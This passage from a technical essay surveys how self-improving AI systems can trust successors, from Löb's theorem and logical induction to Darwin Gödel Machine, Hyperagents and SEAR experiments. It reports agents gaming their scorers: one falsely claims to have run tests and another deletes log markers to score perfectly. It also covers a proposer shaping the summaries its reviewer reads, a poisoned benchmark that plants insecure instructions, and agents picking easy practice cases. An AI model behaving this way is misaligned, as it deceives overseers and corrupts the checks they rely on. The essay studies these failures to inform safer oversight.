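The error doesn't grow as it passes through the rest of the proof. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error tends to zero. This requires further conditions, for example that learning about one decision doesn't change the agent's probabilities for the other. The note discusses replacing this condition with a weaker one or making the agent explore.

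An agent's average number of mistakes per day can tend to zero even if it never stops making them, and some of them may be serious. Suppose it makes one on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 days it has made 100, or one for every 100 days, and after a million days it has made 1,000, or one for every 1,000 days. That may be acceptable for choosing routes, but not for self-modification if any one of those mistakes could permanently damage the agent's judgement. Demski and colleagues suspect that even the best theorems of this kind will have to limit self-modification, because an agent can't learn from experience how a permanent change turns out.

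These theorems show when an agent has no reason to change itself, but not when it should accept a better successor. An agent that already makes the best possible choices has nothing to gain from one. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes his 2025 follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, he has since turned to a question closer to the work of AI companies. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

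A judge might also accept arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It should treat two events as independent unless it has been given a reason to think they are related. Mathematicians often reason this way. A number x near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should be about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it.

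The same reasoning wrongly suggests that there are infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime. One of the two is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A good estimator should abandon its first estimate when this is pointed out. In the delivery firm, suppose a planner breaks the nine-hour limit only if two of its checks both fail, and each fails on 1% of days. The estimator would first put the chance of a violation at 0.01% per day. If an engineer points out that both checks fail whenever it snows, the estimate should rise to nearly 1%.

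Christiano and his co-authors list six properties an estimator should have, including respecting proofs and not changing its answer when somebody repeats an argument. They know of no estimator that has all six. They also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse. This could be a serious weakness in an estimator used to judge successors, because a proposer could search for valid arguments that make a bad successor look good and leave out the rest.

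### Tests with a limit

The firm could also avoid general claims about its successor's reasoning by running the successor and seeing what it does. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show what such tests can guarantee. They treat agents as programs and give a program p the score

J(p) = 1 if p, run on input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0.

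A judge takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject q. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, meaning candidates with J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every improvement. The first theorem is that no judge is both sound and complete for all programs.

The proof uses a present program that scores 0 and a candidate that runs the judge on itself. If the judge accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the judge has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If the judge rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the judge has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

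Their second theorem concerns an easier task, in which the judge only has to pick one improvement whenever the proposer offers any, rather than classify every candidate, and may read the proposer's code. No judge can do this soundly for every proposer, because a proposer can offer copies of the present program and one candidate that outputs 0 if the judge picks it and 1 if it doesn't.

Letting the judge flip coins doesn't get around the first theorem. If the judge is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could simulate all its possible coin flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would be sound and complete, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the judge's code makes the bad candidate harder for a proposer to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a judge that asks a person, but they also don't show that the person would do better.

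The guarantees hold again if the judge sets limits in advance. Suppose it runs each candidate for at most T steps, considers at most B candidates and gives the proposer a fixed time to produce each one. A candidate now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The third theorem is that a judge can run every candidate within these limits, accept only improvements on the limited score, and always find one if the proposer produces its candidates in time and any of them is an improvement.

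The earlier trick fails because the candidate has to simulate the judge. If T is a million steps, the judge may run each of a hundred candidates for a million steps. A candidate that first has to simulate all of that can't finish within its own million steps, so it scores 0. The limits don't have to be constants, but the judge has to be able to calculate them before it starts.

Moser and colleagues checked the three theorems in Lean and say that the mathematics behind them is classical. The two negative results are about the worst case. A firm that is willing to miss some improvements can have a sound judge without any time limit, such as one that accepts only candidates that come with a proof of improvement. Such a judge misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that a candidate is better requires proving that the present program scores 0, and a program may score 0 because it runs forever,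 which the judge's logic can't always prove.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't have the same effect as limiting a test. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners that Critch proved. Let φ[k] be a claim about the number k, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof within the limit k". If a theory proves

□ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k above some number,

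then it proves φ[k] within the limit k for every k above some possibly larger number. The paper uses this to show that two programs will cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will, provided the limit is large enough. In that case, finding the proof makes the claim true. A planner's routes don't become legal because somebody has found a proof, so an agent that relies on its successor's proofs has the same difficulty with short ones. A judge that runs the successor for T steps avoids it, because it observes the result directly and doesn't have to believe any of the successor's proofs.

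Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, build such a limit into a self-improving program. The program simulates its own code for at most T steps, scores the result, and uses the score to change the code. The changed program then does the same. The program can choose T as it runs, but it must have some limit, because the recursion theorem applies only if the simulation always stops. The program relies on a working model of itself instead of a complete proof of its own correctness, which Löb's theorem rules out. This amounts to trusting a successor approximately, over a limited horizon.

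But a judge that tests only up to a horizon can't detect what happens beyond it. If the delivery firm simulates two years, a planner that never sends the vans for servicing may look cheaper than one that does, even if the vans start breaking down in the third year.

Moser and his co-authors show that small losses of this kind can add up. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Its limited score is 0, and its true score is 10. An update lets it solve one task quickly but leaves it unable to solve another. The limited score rises to 1, so the judge accepts the update, while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The program can no longer solve half of its tasks, even though the judge was right about the limited score every time.

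No candidate in this example tries to deceive the judge. Moser and his colleagues suggest periodically repeating the tests with a larger limit, which would reveal the slow solutions the program has lost. They leave open how fast the losses could grow if the proposer learned when to expect the longer tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly treats it as an open question how well existing results about preserving goals hold up when systems built on language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

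### Comparing the remedies

An agent that needs certainty about an unlimited number of successors has the fewest options. Parametric polymorphism comes closest to providing that certainty, but only for goals that the agents can check step by step. Time-limited testing is much easier to apply, and the table shows what it leaves out.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it delivers | What it gives up or costs |
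|---|---|---|---|
| Endless series of theories | ZFC is consistent | Any number of handovers, for goals whose failure a calculation would reveal | Trust in everything the successor proves; a proof that the whole chain is safe |
| Parametric polymorphism | The goal divides into steps | Successors that use the same theory and goal | Full reflection, since each use loses a step; goals that only have to happen eventually |
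| Reflection in higher-order logic | Very large sets exist | Working software that turns "φ is provable" into φ | A stronger axiom for each level of trust; no finished agent |
| Willard's theories | A weak arithmetic is enough | A proof of the theory's own consistency | The principle that any two numbers have a product |
| Assertibility | The underlying arithmetic is sound | Permission to act on an assistant's proof without checking it | The release principle, and "true or false" for statements about assertibility; an extra layer at each handover |
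| Löb-safe logics | Agents can lack full insight into their beliefs | Rules for belief that don't lead to Löb's theorem | Positive introspection; the rules for knowledge still fail with self-reference |
| Probabilistic reflection | The agent can have probabilities that no computer can calculate | Almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities | Exact self-knowledge; the procrastination paradox remains |
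| Logical induction | Unlimited time to learn | Trust in the beliefs of its later self | Any guarantee by a given date, or about actions |
| Updateless tiling | A fair environment, coordinated decisions and good estimates of later choices | No reason to rewrite itself | Most kinds of self-modification; help in choosing a better successor |
| Heuristic estimators | Somebody can find a suitable estimator | Best guesses that new arguments can change | Certainty; no known estimator has the desired properties |
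| Time-limited tests | Limits that the judge can calculate in advance | Sound and complete search on the limited score | Any guarantee about what happens beyond the limit |

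## Justification without a fixed core

Most ways around Löb's theorem keep something fixed, such as a theory or a time limit, and the system uses it to judge its successors. Some writers think a reasoner can do without this. They reject the premise that no procedure controls itself, and allow every part of the system to be revised, including the part that judges.

### An endless tower run by a finite program

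The reflective tower that Steunebrink reduced to a bungalow comes from 3-Lisp, a programming language that Brian Cantwell Smith described in 1982. Every interpreter in the tower is itself a 3-Lisp program. An interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, a copy at level 2 runs that interpreter, and so on without end.

When a program adds code to the interpreter above it, that code receives the expression the interpreter was working on, the current values of the variables, and a description of what the interpreter was going to do next. Programmers can use these to write a debugger or invent a new kind of command. They can also write a procedure called QUIT that ignores that description, which stops the interpreter at level 1 and leaves the user typing to the one at level 2.

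No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but Jim des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains why it doesn't have to. He calls a level "boring" if it only runs the standard interpreter's own code. All but finitely many levels are boring, unless a program keeps adding code higher and higher up. If a program adds no code to the levels above it, a conventional piece of software, which des Rivières calls G, can run it directly. G deals with other programs like this:

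1. It starts running the user's program directly.
2. If the program adds code to level 1, G works out what state the level 1 interpreter would be in if it had been running from the start. G then runs that interpreter, which runs the user's program.
3. If the code at level 1 adds code to level 2, G moves up again in the same way.
4. When a level goes back to routine work, G stores that level's state and moves down.

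The last step saves a lot of time, because each extra interpreter can make a program ten or more times slower. It is also the hardest to get right, because the user's code may have left a "time bomb" at a higher level, and G has to be able to return there as soon as the level stops being boring. A program that keeps climbing never finishes, just like an ordinary program that calls itself forever.

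G itself stays fixed. A 3-Lisp program can change what the interpreter does at any level it reaches, but G carries out every change. G runs on the hardware and isn't part of any level of the tower. The interpreter's code also doesn't specify how the language stores data or handles errors. Much of that is inside built-in procedures, which a program can call but can't open up. Des Rivières's 1983 draft puts their number at about 35.

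Even the explanation of the tower is written in a language outside it. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, complained that some earlier accounts made sense only to people who already understood reflective towers. They described the tower in Scheme, a conventional relative of Lisp, as a list of interpreters with a short rule that produces the next one whenever a program needs it.

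3-Lisp therefore shows that a program can reach any level of its own interpretation, as long as something outside the tower carries out the computation. It doesn't help a program decide which changes to make; QUIT, for example, stops an interpreter whether or not that is a good idea.

### Examining reasoning with the same reasoning

Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) is about reasons rather than access, and in particular about how to answer someone who keeps asking "Why do you believe that?" Suppose the delivery firm expects a new planner to save time tomorrow because it saved time on a hundred past days. If someone asks why tomorrow should resemble the past, the firm can only reply that new days have usually resembled earlier ones, which already assumes that the past is a guide to tomorrow.

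More data won't settle this, because what the data support depends on one's starting assumptions. Yudkowsky gives the example of drawing nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker chose the chance of red at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. But if the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven red and four white remain, and the probability is 7/11.

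He advises treating "Should I trust my brain?" like any other question. We can look at how well brains have worked, on which problems, and how they came to exist. Evolution gives us reasons for doubt, since it shaped our brains for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. It also gives us some reason for trust, since it would quickly have eliminated creatures that always expected the opposite of what they had seen before. We have to use our brains to work all this out, since even someone who decides to trust a computer program instead makes that decision with their brain.

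Yudkowsky keeps examining an assumption even when the examination relies on it, and he distinguishes this from declaring the assumption beyond question. If the assumption fails, he changes it and starts again with the improved version.

This doesn't make every circular justification acceptable. Suppose a sheet of paper contains two claims: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first claim supports both, but nothing in the sheet's history would explain how it came to have the right figure. If a brain evolved in a world with regular patterns, its history could explain why it often gets things right.

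Yudkowsky gives no precise test for telling the two kinds of circle apart. He thinks common sense should be enough, and he admits that people who want to believe nonsense will call it a reflective loop. That may be good enough for a person, but the designer of a judge would have to write that common sense into code.

### Learning when no feedback is certain

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* tries to turn a similar outlook into a method for machine learning. Its main example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes in speech and sometimes wrongly correct a child, and even linguists can't state all the rules of grammar. Children still learn to speak well, without any perfect authority to learn from.

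A designer who can't write down the right criterion could let the system learn it from examples. But then the designer needs a standard for good learning. The system could learn that as well, which requires a standard for learning how to learn, and so on. Demski thinks each step back gains something but leaves a new standard to specify. He proposes that the system learn at every level at once and never treat feedback at any level as certain.

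No one can teach a system separately at infinitely many levels, so what it learns at one level has to help at the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful almost everywhere. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, points out that people can comment on only a limited number of levels. If the system learned nothing about the higher levels from those comments, it would stay so uncertain about them that it could hardly learn at the lower levels either.

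Suppose an engineer grades the delivery program's routes, and the program notices that her grades are less reliable just before lunch. It can then give less weight to those grades and to anything she says about the judge at that time.

Demski also wants every adaptive part of the system to be open to correction. If one part adjusted the others in response to comments, but couldn't be commented on itself, nobody could correct its mistakes. Hyperagents removes a similar restriction by making the meta-agent editable.

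The usual mathematics of learning makes this difficult. Suppose a program gives 20% probability to hypothesis A, 20% to a similar hypothesis B, and 60% to an unrelated hypothesis C. An engineer finds that A is malicious and deletes it. The remaining probabilities have to add up to 100%, so B rises to 25% and C to 75%. We would want the program to lower B's probability because B resembles A, but deleting A has raised it.

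As a first attempt at a solution, Demski suggests recursive quantilizers. A quantilizer is a program that deliberately doesn't look for the best option. It needs three things:

- a value function, which scores options
- a "safe" distribution, a source of options that are rarely disastrous
- a percentage

If the percentage is 10, the quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring tenth of the safe distribution. Suppose the firm's human dispatcher drafts one disastrous plan in every 10,000. Even if the value function puts every disaster in the top tenth, the quantilizer will choose a disaster only once in 1,000 times. A program that always took the highest-scoring plan could choose one every time.

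In Demski's design, other quantilizers choose the value function, the safe distribution and the percentage, and further quantilizers choose those quantilizers' settings. To replace this endless series with a single process, he makes every output a package containing an action, a value function, a safe distribution and a percentage. The process takes the value function from one package, the safe distribution from a second and the percentage from a third, and uses them to choose a new package. He then looks for a stationary distribution, a mixture of packages that the process leaves unchanged.

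A mixture can reproduce itself and still be bad. If a package's safe distribution contains only that package, the process will choose it again every time, however bad its action is. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the process starts. Demski makes a similar point about his approach in general, since a system that starts out malign could also interpret people's corrections in malign ways. He hopes for a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which corrections improve the system. His design avoids a fixed judge, but it needs a good starting point and uses the same rule for combining three packages at every level.

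### Goals that settle under revision

Goertzel's GOLEM kept its goal and its tests fixed. Ten years later, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel doubts that this would work for an AI as intelligent as a person. He argues that the system's adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system can ask people to change the fixed parts, bribe them to do it, or negotiate with them. He would rather give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals should change.

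In the simplest version, each revision has to change the goals less than the previous one did:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c < 1.

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, N is the time between revisions, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. The number c is the same for every revision.

Suppose the delivery program's criterion is hours of driving plus w for each late delivery, and d is the difference in w. The program starts with w = 0, the first revision raises it to 1, and c is 0.8. The second revision has to change w by less than 0.8, the third by less than 0.64, and so on. However many revisions there are, the total change can't exceed

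1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

| Revision | Limit on this change | Limit on total change so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 4.46 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4.94 |

The limit depends heavily on c. If c were 0.99, w could move by up to 100. Even if each change is smaller than the last, the total can eventually pass any limit. This happens with changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because the ratio of each change to the one before it approaches 1.

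The condition limits how far the goals move but not in which direction. One copy of the program could end up with w near 5 and another with w near −5, which would reward late deliveries. Goertzel draws on the contraction mapping theorem, by which repeated revision leads to the same resting point from any start if the revision procedure brings any two sets of goals closer together. A program can take smaller and smaller steps without meeting this stronger condition, but Goertzel argues informally that the metagoal would produce it on average.

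He also expects outside events to keep disturbing the goals, so the changes shrink to a small "tremor" instead of stopping. He thinks the metagoal would still prevent unbounded drift, but the condition alone doesn't guarantee this, because nothing in it pulls w back to where it started. Suppose outside events can add 0.1 to each change. The changes then settle at up to 0.5 per revision, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. They would be harmless if they kept w around one value, but if they all go in the same direction, w will have moved by more than 50 after a hundred revisions.

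In more flexible versions, the system can also revise the metagoal and the way it measures differences. Changes to these must also get smaller each time, according to the measure in use at the time. Goertzel introduces a "super-metric" that never changes to argue that everything settles. The system doesn't use this super-metric, but the reason for expecting the system to settle still rests on it as a fixed standard.

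Anyone who wanted to rely on the limit of five units for a real system would have to show several things:

- The measure captures everything that matters about the goals. If it covers only w, the program could stop caring about drivers' hours, and the measured change would be zero.
- The same c holds for every revision, including rare ones. Fifty small revisions don't prove that the fifty-first won't move w by 40.
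- The system keeps following the metagoal, although it spends most of its effort on other goals and each revision could weaken the metagoal's influence.
- Disturbances from outside are too small, or cancel out too well, to add up.

Goertzel discusses most of these problems himself. He sketches proofs, and he aims to bias a system towards stable goals, not to guarantee them. If the system itself had to prove that all its later versions would meet the condition, it would also face the Löbian obstacle.

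### When every part approves and all are wrong

Parts that approve each other can be consistent and still wrong. Yudkowsky describes beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that has always failed, they answer that its past failures make it more likely to work next time.

Suppose the delivery program reasons this way. A bridge has been closed every day this year, so the program expects it to be open tomorrow and sends vans over it. The judge finds that the planner's last 300 forecasts were all wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, an ordinary rule of thumb, would give the next forecast a 1/302 chance of being right. The judge reverses that rule and gives it a 301/302 chance, so each new failure makes the program more confident. The judge approves the planner, and if asked to review its own rule,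 it approves that for the same reason.

Yudkowsky accepts that most randomly generated minds that settled into agreement with themselves would be wrong, but he answers that our minds didn't arise at random, because they had to survive. A similar argument could be made for a trained AI, since a model that always expected patterns to break would do badly in training. But training only removes faults that affect the results of training, and it might never include a decision in which a judge approves its own replacement.

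The objection also applies to a fixed core, since locking in the backwards judge wouldn't correct it. If the firm locks in a good judge instead, it does so because its engineers used their own reasoning to examine the judge and found it good. They can't justify all of that reasoning without relying on some of it, so a fixed base also rests on something that people accept without further support.

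Fixed cores still have two advantages. The engineers' reasoning doesn't depend on the judge, so a fault in the judge needn't affect their examination of it. Wheeler's test similarly uses a second compiler to check the first. The engineers' examination also stays valid as long as the judge doesn't change, whereas a check of a revisable judge may be out of date after its next revision.

Revision is better when a fault doesn't hide the evidence of itself. If the judge that scored crashes as zero hours weren't locked, the rest of the program could detect that no van had left the depot and repair the judge. The judge whose rule is that every pattern will break can't be repaired from inside, because that rule counts its past failures as evidence that it will succeed. A designer might therefore leave most of the system open to revision but have outsiders examine the rules by which it learns from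 evidence.

### People as the final judge

The obvious outsiders are people. If the firm's engineers make the final decision on every change, the program doesn't need a permanent judge of its own. The engineers also have evidence that the program didn't produce, such as phone calls from angry customers, and they can decide whether late deliveries should count.

This doesn't give the firm a fixed core, because people change their minds. An engineer who works with the program for a year may come to adopt its criteria for a good route. She also has to examine her own judgement by using it, so Yudkowsky's account applies to her too.

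Relying on engineers to approve changes also adds a good deal to the trusted base. The engineers have to know what they want, understand the changes they approve, and have enough time to review them. If the program generates 200 changes in an eight-hour day, one engineer has 2.4 minutes for each. If she reads only ten of them, chosen at random, and lets the rest through, a bad change has a 95% chance of going in unread.

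The reviewer probably can't read the code in 2.4 minutes, so she'll rely on a summary. If the program writes the summary, it controls part of the evidence she uses to judge it. A proposer that learns from her decisions may also get better at winning approval without suggesting better changes, as DeepSeek's prover did when it exploited a flaw in Lean's tooling.

*Learning Normativity* argues that feedback on results alone can't eliminate manipulation. If the engineer sees only that a planner saved ten hours, she may approve it even if it got that figure by leaving out the worst days. She has to be able to object to how the planner reached a result, even when the result looks fine. Demski thinks it's unrealistic to expect people to do this without powerful tools for seeing inside the system. The system would also have to use what it learns from simple cases that people can understand to handle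 harder ones that they can't.

Those tools would then be in the trusted base too, along with the software that carries out the engineers' decisions.

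## What present self-improving systems keep fixed

Few current self-improving systems require a person to approve each change. Most run the changed version on a set of test tasks and use its score to decide what happens next. Some can now rewrite even the code that proposes changes, but their designers nearly always prevent them from changing how they are scored.

### What two systems can and can't edit

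Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in a 2025 paper of that name, replacing the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The DGM starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which the system scores on programming problems. Agents that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks the next ones to modify.

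The agent's task is to edit code, so getting better at the task should also make it better at editing itself. But the step that chooses what to improve is fixed. In that step, a language model follows a prompt written by the researchers. It studies the agent's code and the record of one attempt at a problem, then chooses a single improvement. The prompt is about coding agents, so it is little use for other tasks.

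Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this restriction in *Hyperagents*. Adding another system to improve the fixed step would start an infinite regress, so they put the task agent and the meta agent in a single program, called a hyperagent. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
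|---|---|---|
| The agent's code, including prompts and tools | Editable | Editable |
| Instruction generation, which decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable, as part of the meta agent |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evaluation, meaning the tasks and the scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Parent selection, which decides which agents to modify next | Fixed | Fixed, except in one preliminary trial |
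| Sandbox, which isolates the agents from other systems | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents therefore answers the regress of proposers, in which every fixed proposer limits what the system can become. It ends the regress of trust at a fixed judge. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluation and other outer parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming their scores, and to make runs comparable. They add that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware.

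This judge seldom rejects an agent outright. Every agent that runs enters the archive, and its score affects how likely the system is to choose it as a parent. The weight of an agent in this choice is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has produced three others has a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. One that scores 0.4 and has produced none has a weight of 0.119, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. This gives a weak agent a chance to lead to a stronger one, and a bad change does little damage while the better versions remain in the archive. The delivery firm could search for planners this way, but it would still need a stricter judge before it sent one's routes to drivers.

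*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) adds another editable level and again stops at a fixed one. A single language model with fixed weights works at all three levels. At the bottom, it performs tasks using a harness, the code that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. One level up, it rewrites the harness. At the top, it rewrites the strategy for rewriting the harness, but the code that runs this top level never changes. The model also cannot control the scoring or how tasks are divided into training and test sets.

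Zhou tried this on text-based games. Scores rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI and 15 on MiniHack, but didn't improve on the much harder NLE, which is based on NetHack. Changing the harness can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task, and a model that almost always fails gets few useful signals about what to change.

### Whether an editable improver helps

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on four kinds of task: writing code, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They ran each method five times and reported the median score.

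The main experiment combined the paper and robot tasks, and each run lasted 100 rounds. Agents could see their results on training tasks, but the researchers held back the test tasks until the end. To test whether editing the meta agent mattered, they included a version in which the original meta agent made every change.

| Method | Paper review, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
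| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with the frozen meta agent on both tasks. Their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant.

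The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and in the typical run the frozen meta agent never produced an agent that fixed this. Guessing in the right format would have scored about 0.5, so hyperagents' real gain in judging papers was much smaller than 0.710.

The experiment shows that an editable improver can beat a very simple fixed one. It gives less support to the idea that any fixed improver holds a system back, because a fixed step that people had adapted to the tasks did nearly as well as the editable improver. There were also just five runs, so a paired test could reach the usual 5% threshold only if all five pairs favoured the same method and the test was one-sided, which gives a p-value of 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

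Hyperagents had no clear advantage on programming, the domain the DGM's fixed step was designed for. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the DGM's had risen from 0.142 to 0.307.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the meta agents had learned something general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and tested them on grading mathematics, which those runs hadn't included. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and measured the gain on test problems. They also transferred the two parts of each hyperagent separately.

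| Part transferred | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The meta agent alone produced 0.620 of the 0.630 gain. In the earlier runs, meta agents had written tools useful for almost any task, such as a record of each version's scores and notes on what had worked. One hyperagent had added a warning to flag agents that gave nearly everything the same answer. It flagged a paper reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After a correction, the reviewer's accuracy rose to 63%.

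The transferred meta agents seem to have provided a head start more than a higher limit. In a longer test, where the meta agents could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch. The difference was not significant.

In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring fixed but also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for selecting parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon wrote versions of a standard formula that favours high scores but gives a bonus to options tried less often. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, their rules led to a score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was significant, so the trial shows that agents can edit this rule without ruining the search, but it doesn't establish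 that they should.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Scores stopped rising within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks never changed. They counted rounds rather than computation, and later agents could make more calls to the language model in each round. The paper-review score measures agreement with past decisions, some of which the model may have memorised, and the robot experiments used one robot and two tasks. They don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

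### When the system can influence its judge

A judge whose code the system cannot edit can still depend on evidence that the system controls. In an example from the DGM paper, some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run, so the researchers set the system the goal of reducing such claims. They scored agents with a check that looked for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The scoring code ran as written, but part of its evidence came from code that the agent could edit.

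The test tasks can also be flawed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in a benchmark for a hyperagent. The tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which no independent authority had vouched for. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

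According to the same survey, a change to how a system improves itself may invalidate earlier checks. Suppose the delivery firm found that its judge missed 1% of the old proposer's bad planners. A new proposer may make different mistakes, and the judge might miss half of its bad planners. The survey also found that studies of such changes measure gains in ability more directly than whether safety constraints still hold.

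A judge that a system builds for itself can be wrong from the start. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents practise controlling simulated and real robots, and let them save useful code and notes for later sessions. In one simulated setting, the agents had no outside judge during practice, so they had to judge for themselves whether they had succeeded.

In its first session, one agent wrote a verifier to check whether it had placed objects correctly. It calibrated the verifier on sixteen attempts, only three of which had failed. None of the three had involved any movement, so the verifier had no example of an attempt that moved something and still failed. The verifier later reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent stopped trying whenever the verifier reported success, which ended 637 attempts without another grasp. The agent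 also saved the verifier's conclusion as a fact, which carried over into every later session.

This run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same setup but without that verifier scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Part of the gap may be luck, since two identical runs elsewhere in the study differed by 20.9 points. The 91% is stronger evidence because it comes from checking the verifier's reports. Locking the verifier would not have helped, and nothing in the process required anyone to test it again.

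Even an honest outside evaluator can give a misleading result if the system being evaluated chooses the cases. In Wang and colleagues' work with real robots, the agents had to reset the scene after each attempt. An outside evaluator judged the attempts from photographs, and practice ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point, but when an operator then set up ten new scenes for each, only one run succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on only four each.

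The agents had been giving themselves easy practice starts. In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. Only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 starts. The delivery program could similarly raise its planner's score by choosing easy past days to test it on.

Designers can let a system write its own tests without relying on those tests alone. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes SEAL, a method in which an agent can revise both its program and its tests. Before a new program goes into use, software outside the agent compares it with the current one on a sealed audit, which allows the score to fall only by a limited amount.

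The verifier may need to improve too. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a robot system, HexaAnything, whose verifier must stay independent of the model that proposes actions. Any change to the verifier must pass a separate set of tests before it is adopted. The designers also keep cases where the verifier disagreed with the benchmark as counterexamples. A set of tests that included objects in the wrong place would probably have exposed the flaw in the SEAR agent's verifier. Someone else still has to choose and maintain the tests used to judge the verifier.

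### Statistical gates

A judge that tests changes on a sample will sometimes accept a bad one by chance, even if nobody tries to deceive it. These risks add up, as they did when the firm kept replacing its judges. If each of 1,000 independent changes carries a 0.1% chance that the judge accepts something harmful, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the risk of error over a whole series of changes. The system can search for changes in any way, but a separate confirmation test then checks whether there is enough evidence that a change improves the score on a chosen objective. Each test has its own limit on the probability of error, and these limits together stay within a fixed total.

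For example, the firm could set its total budget at 5% and allow change number k an error probability of

0.05/(k(k + 1)).

The first change gets an error limit of 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when we add the limits. After n changes, the total is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always below 5%. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the firm doesn't have to assume the errors are independent.

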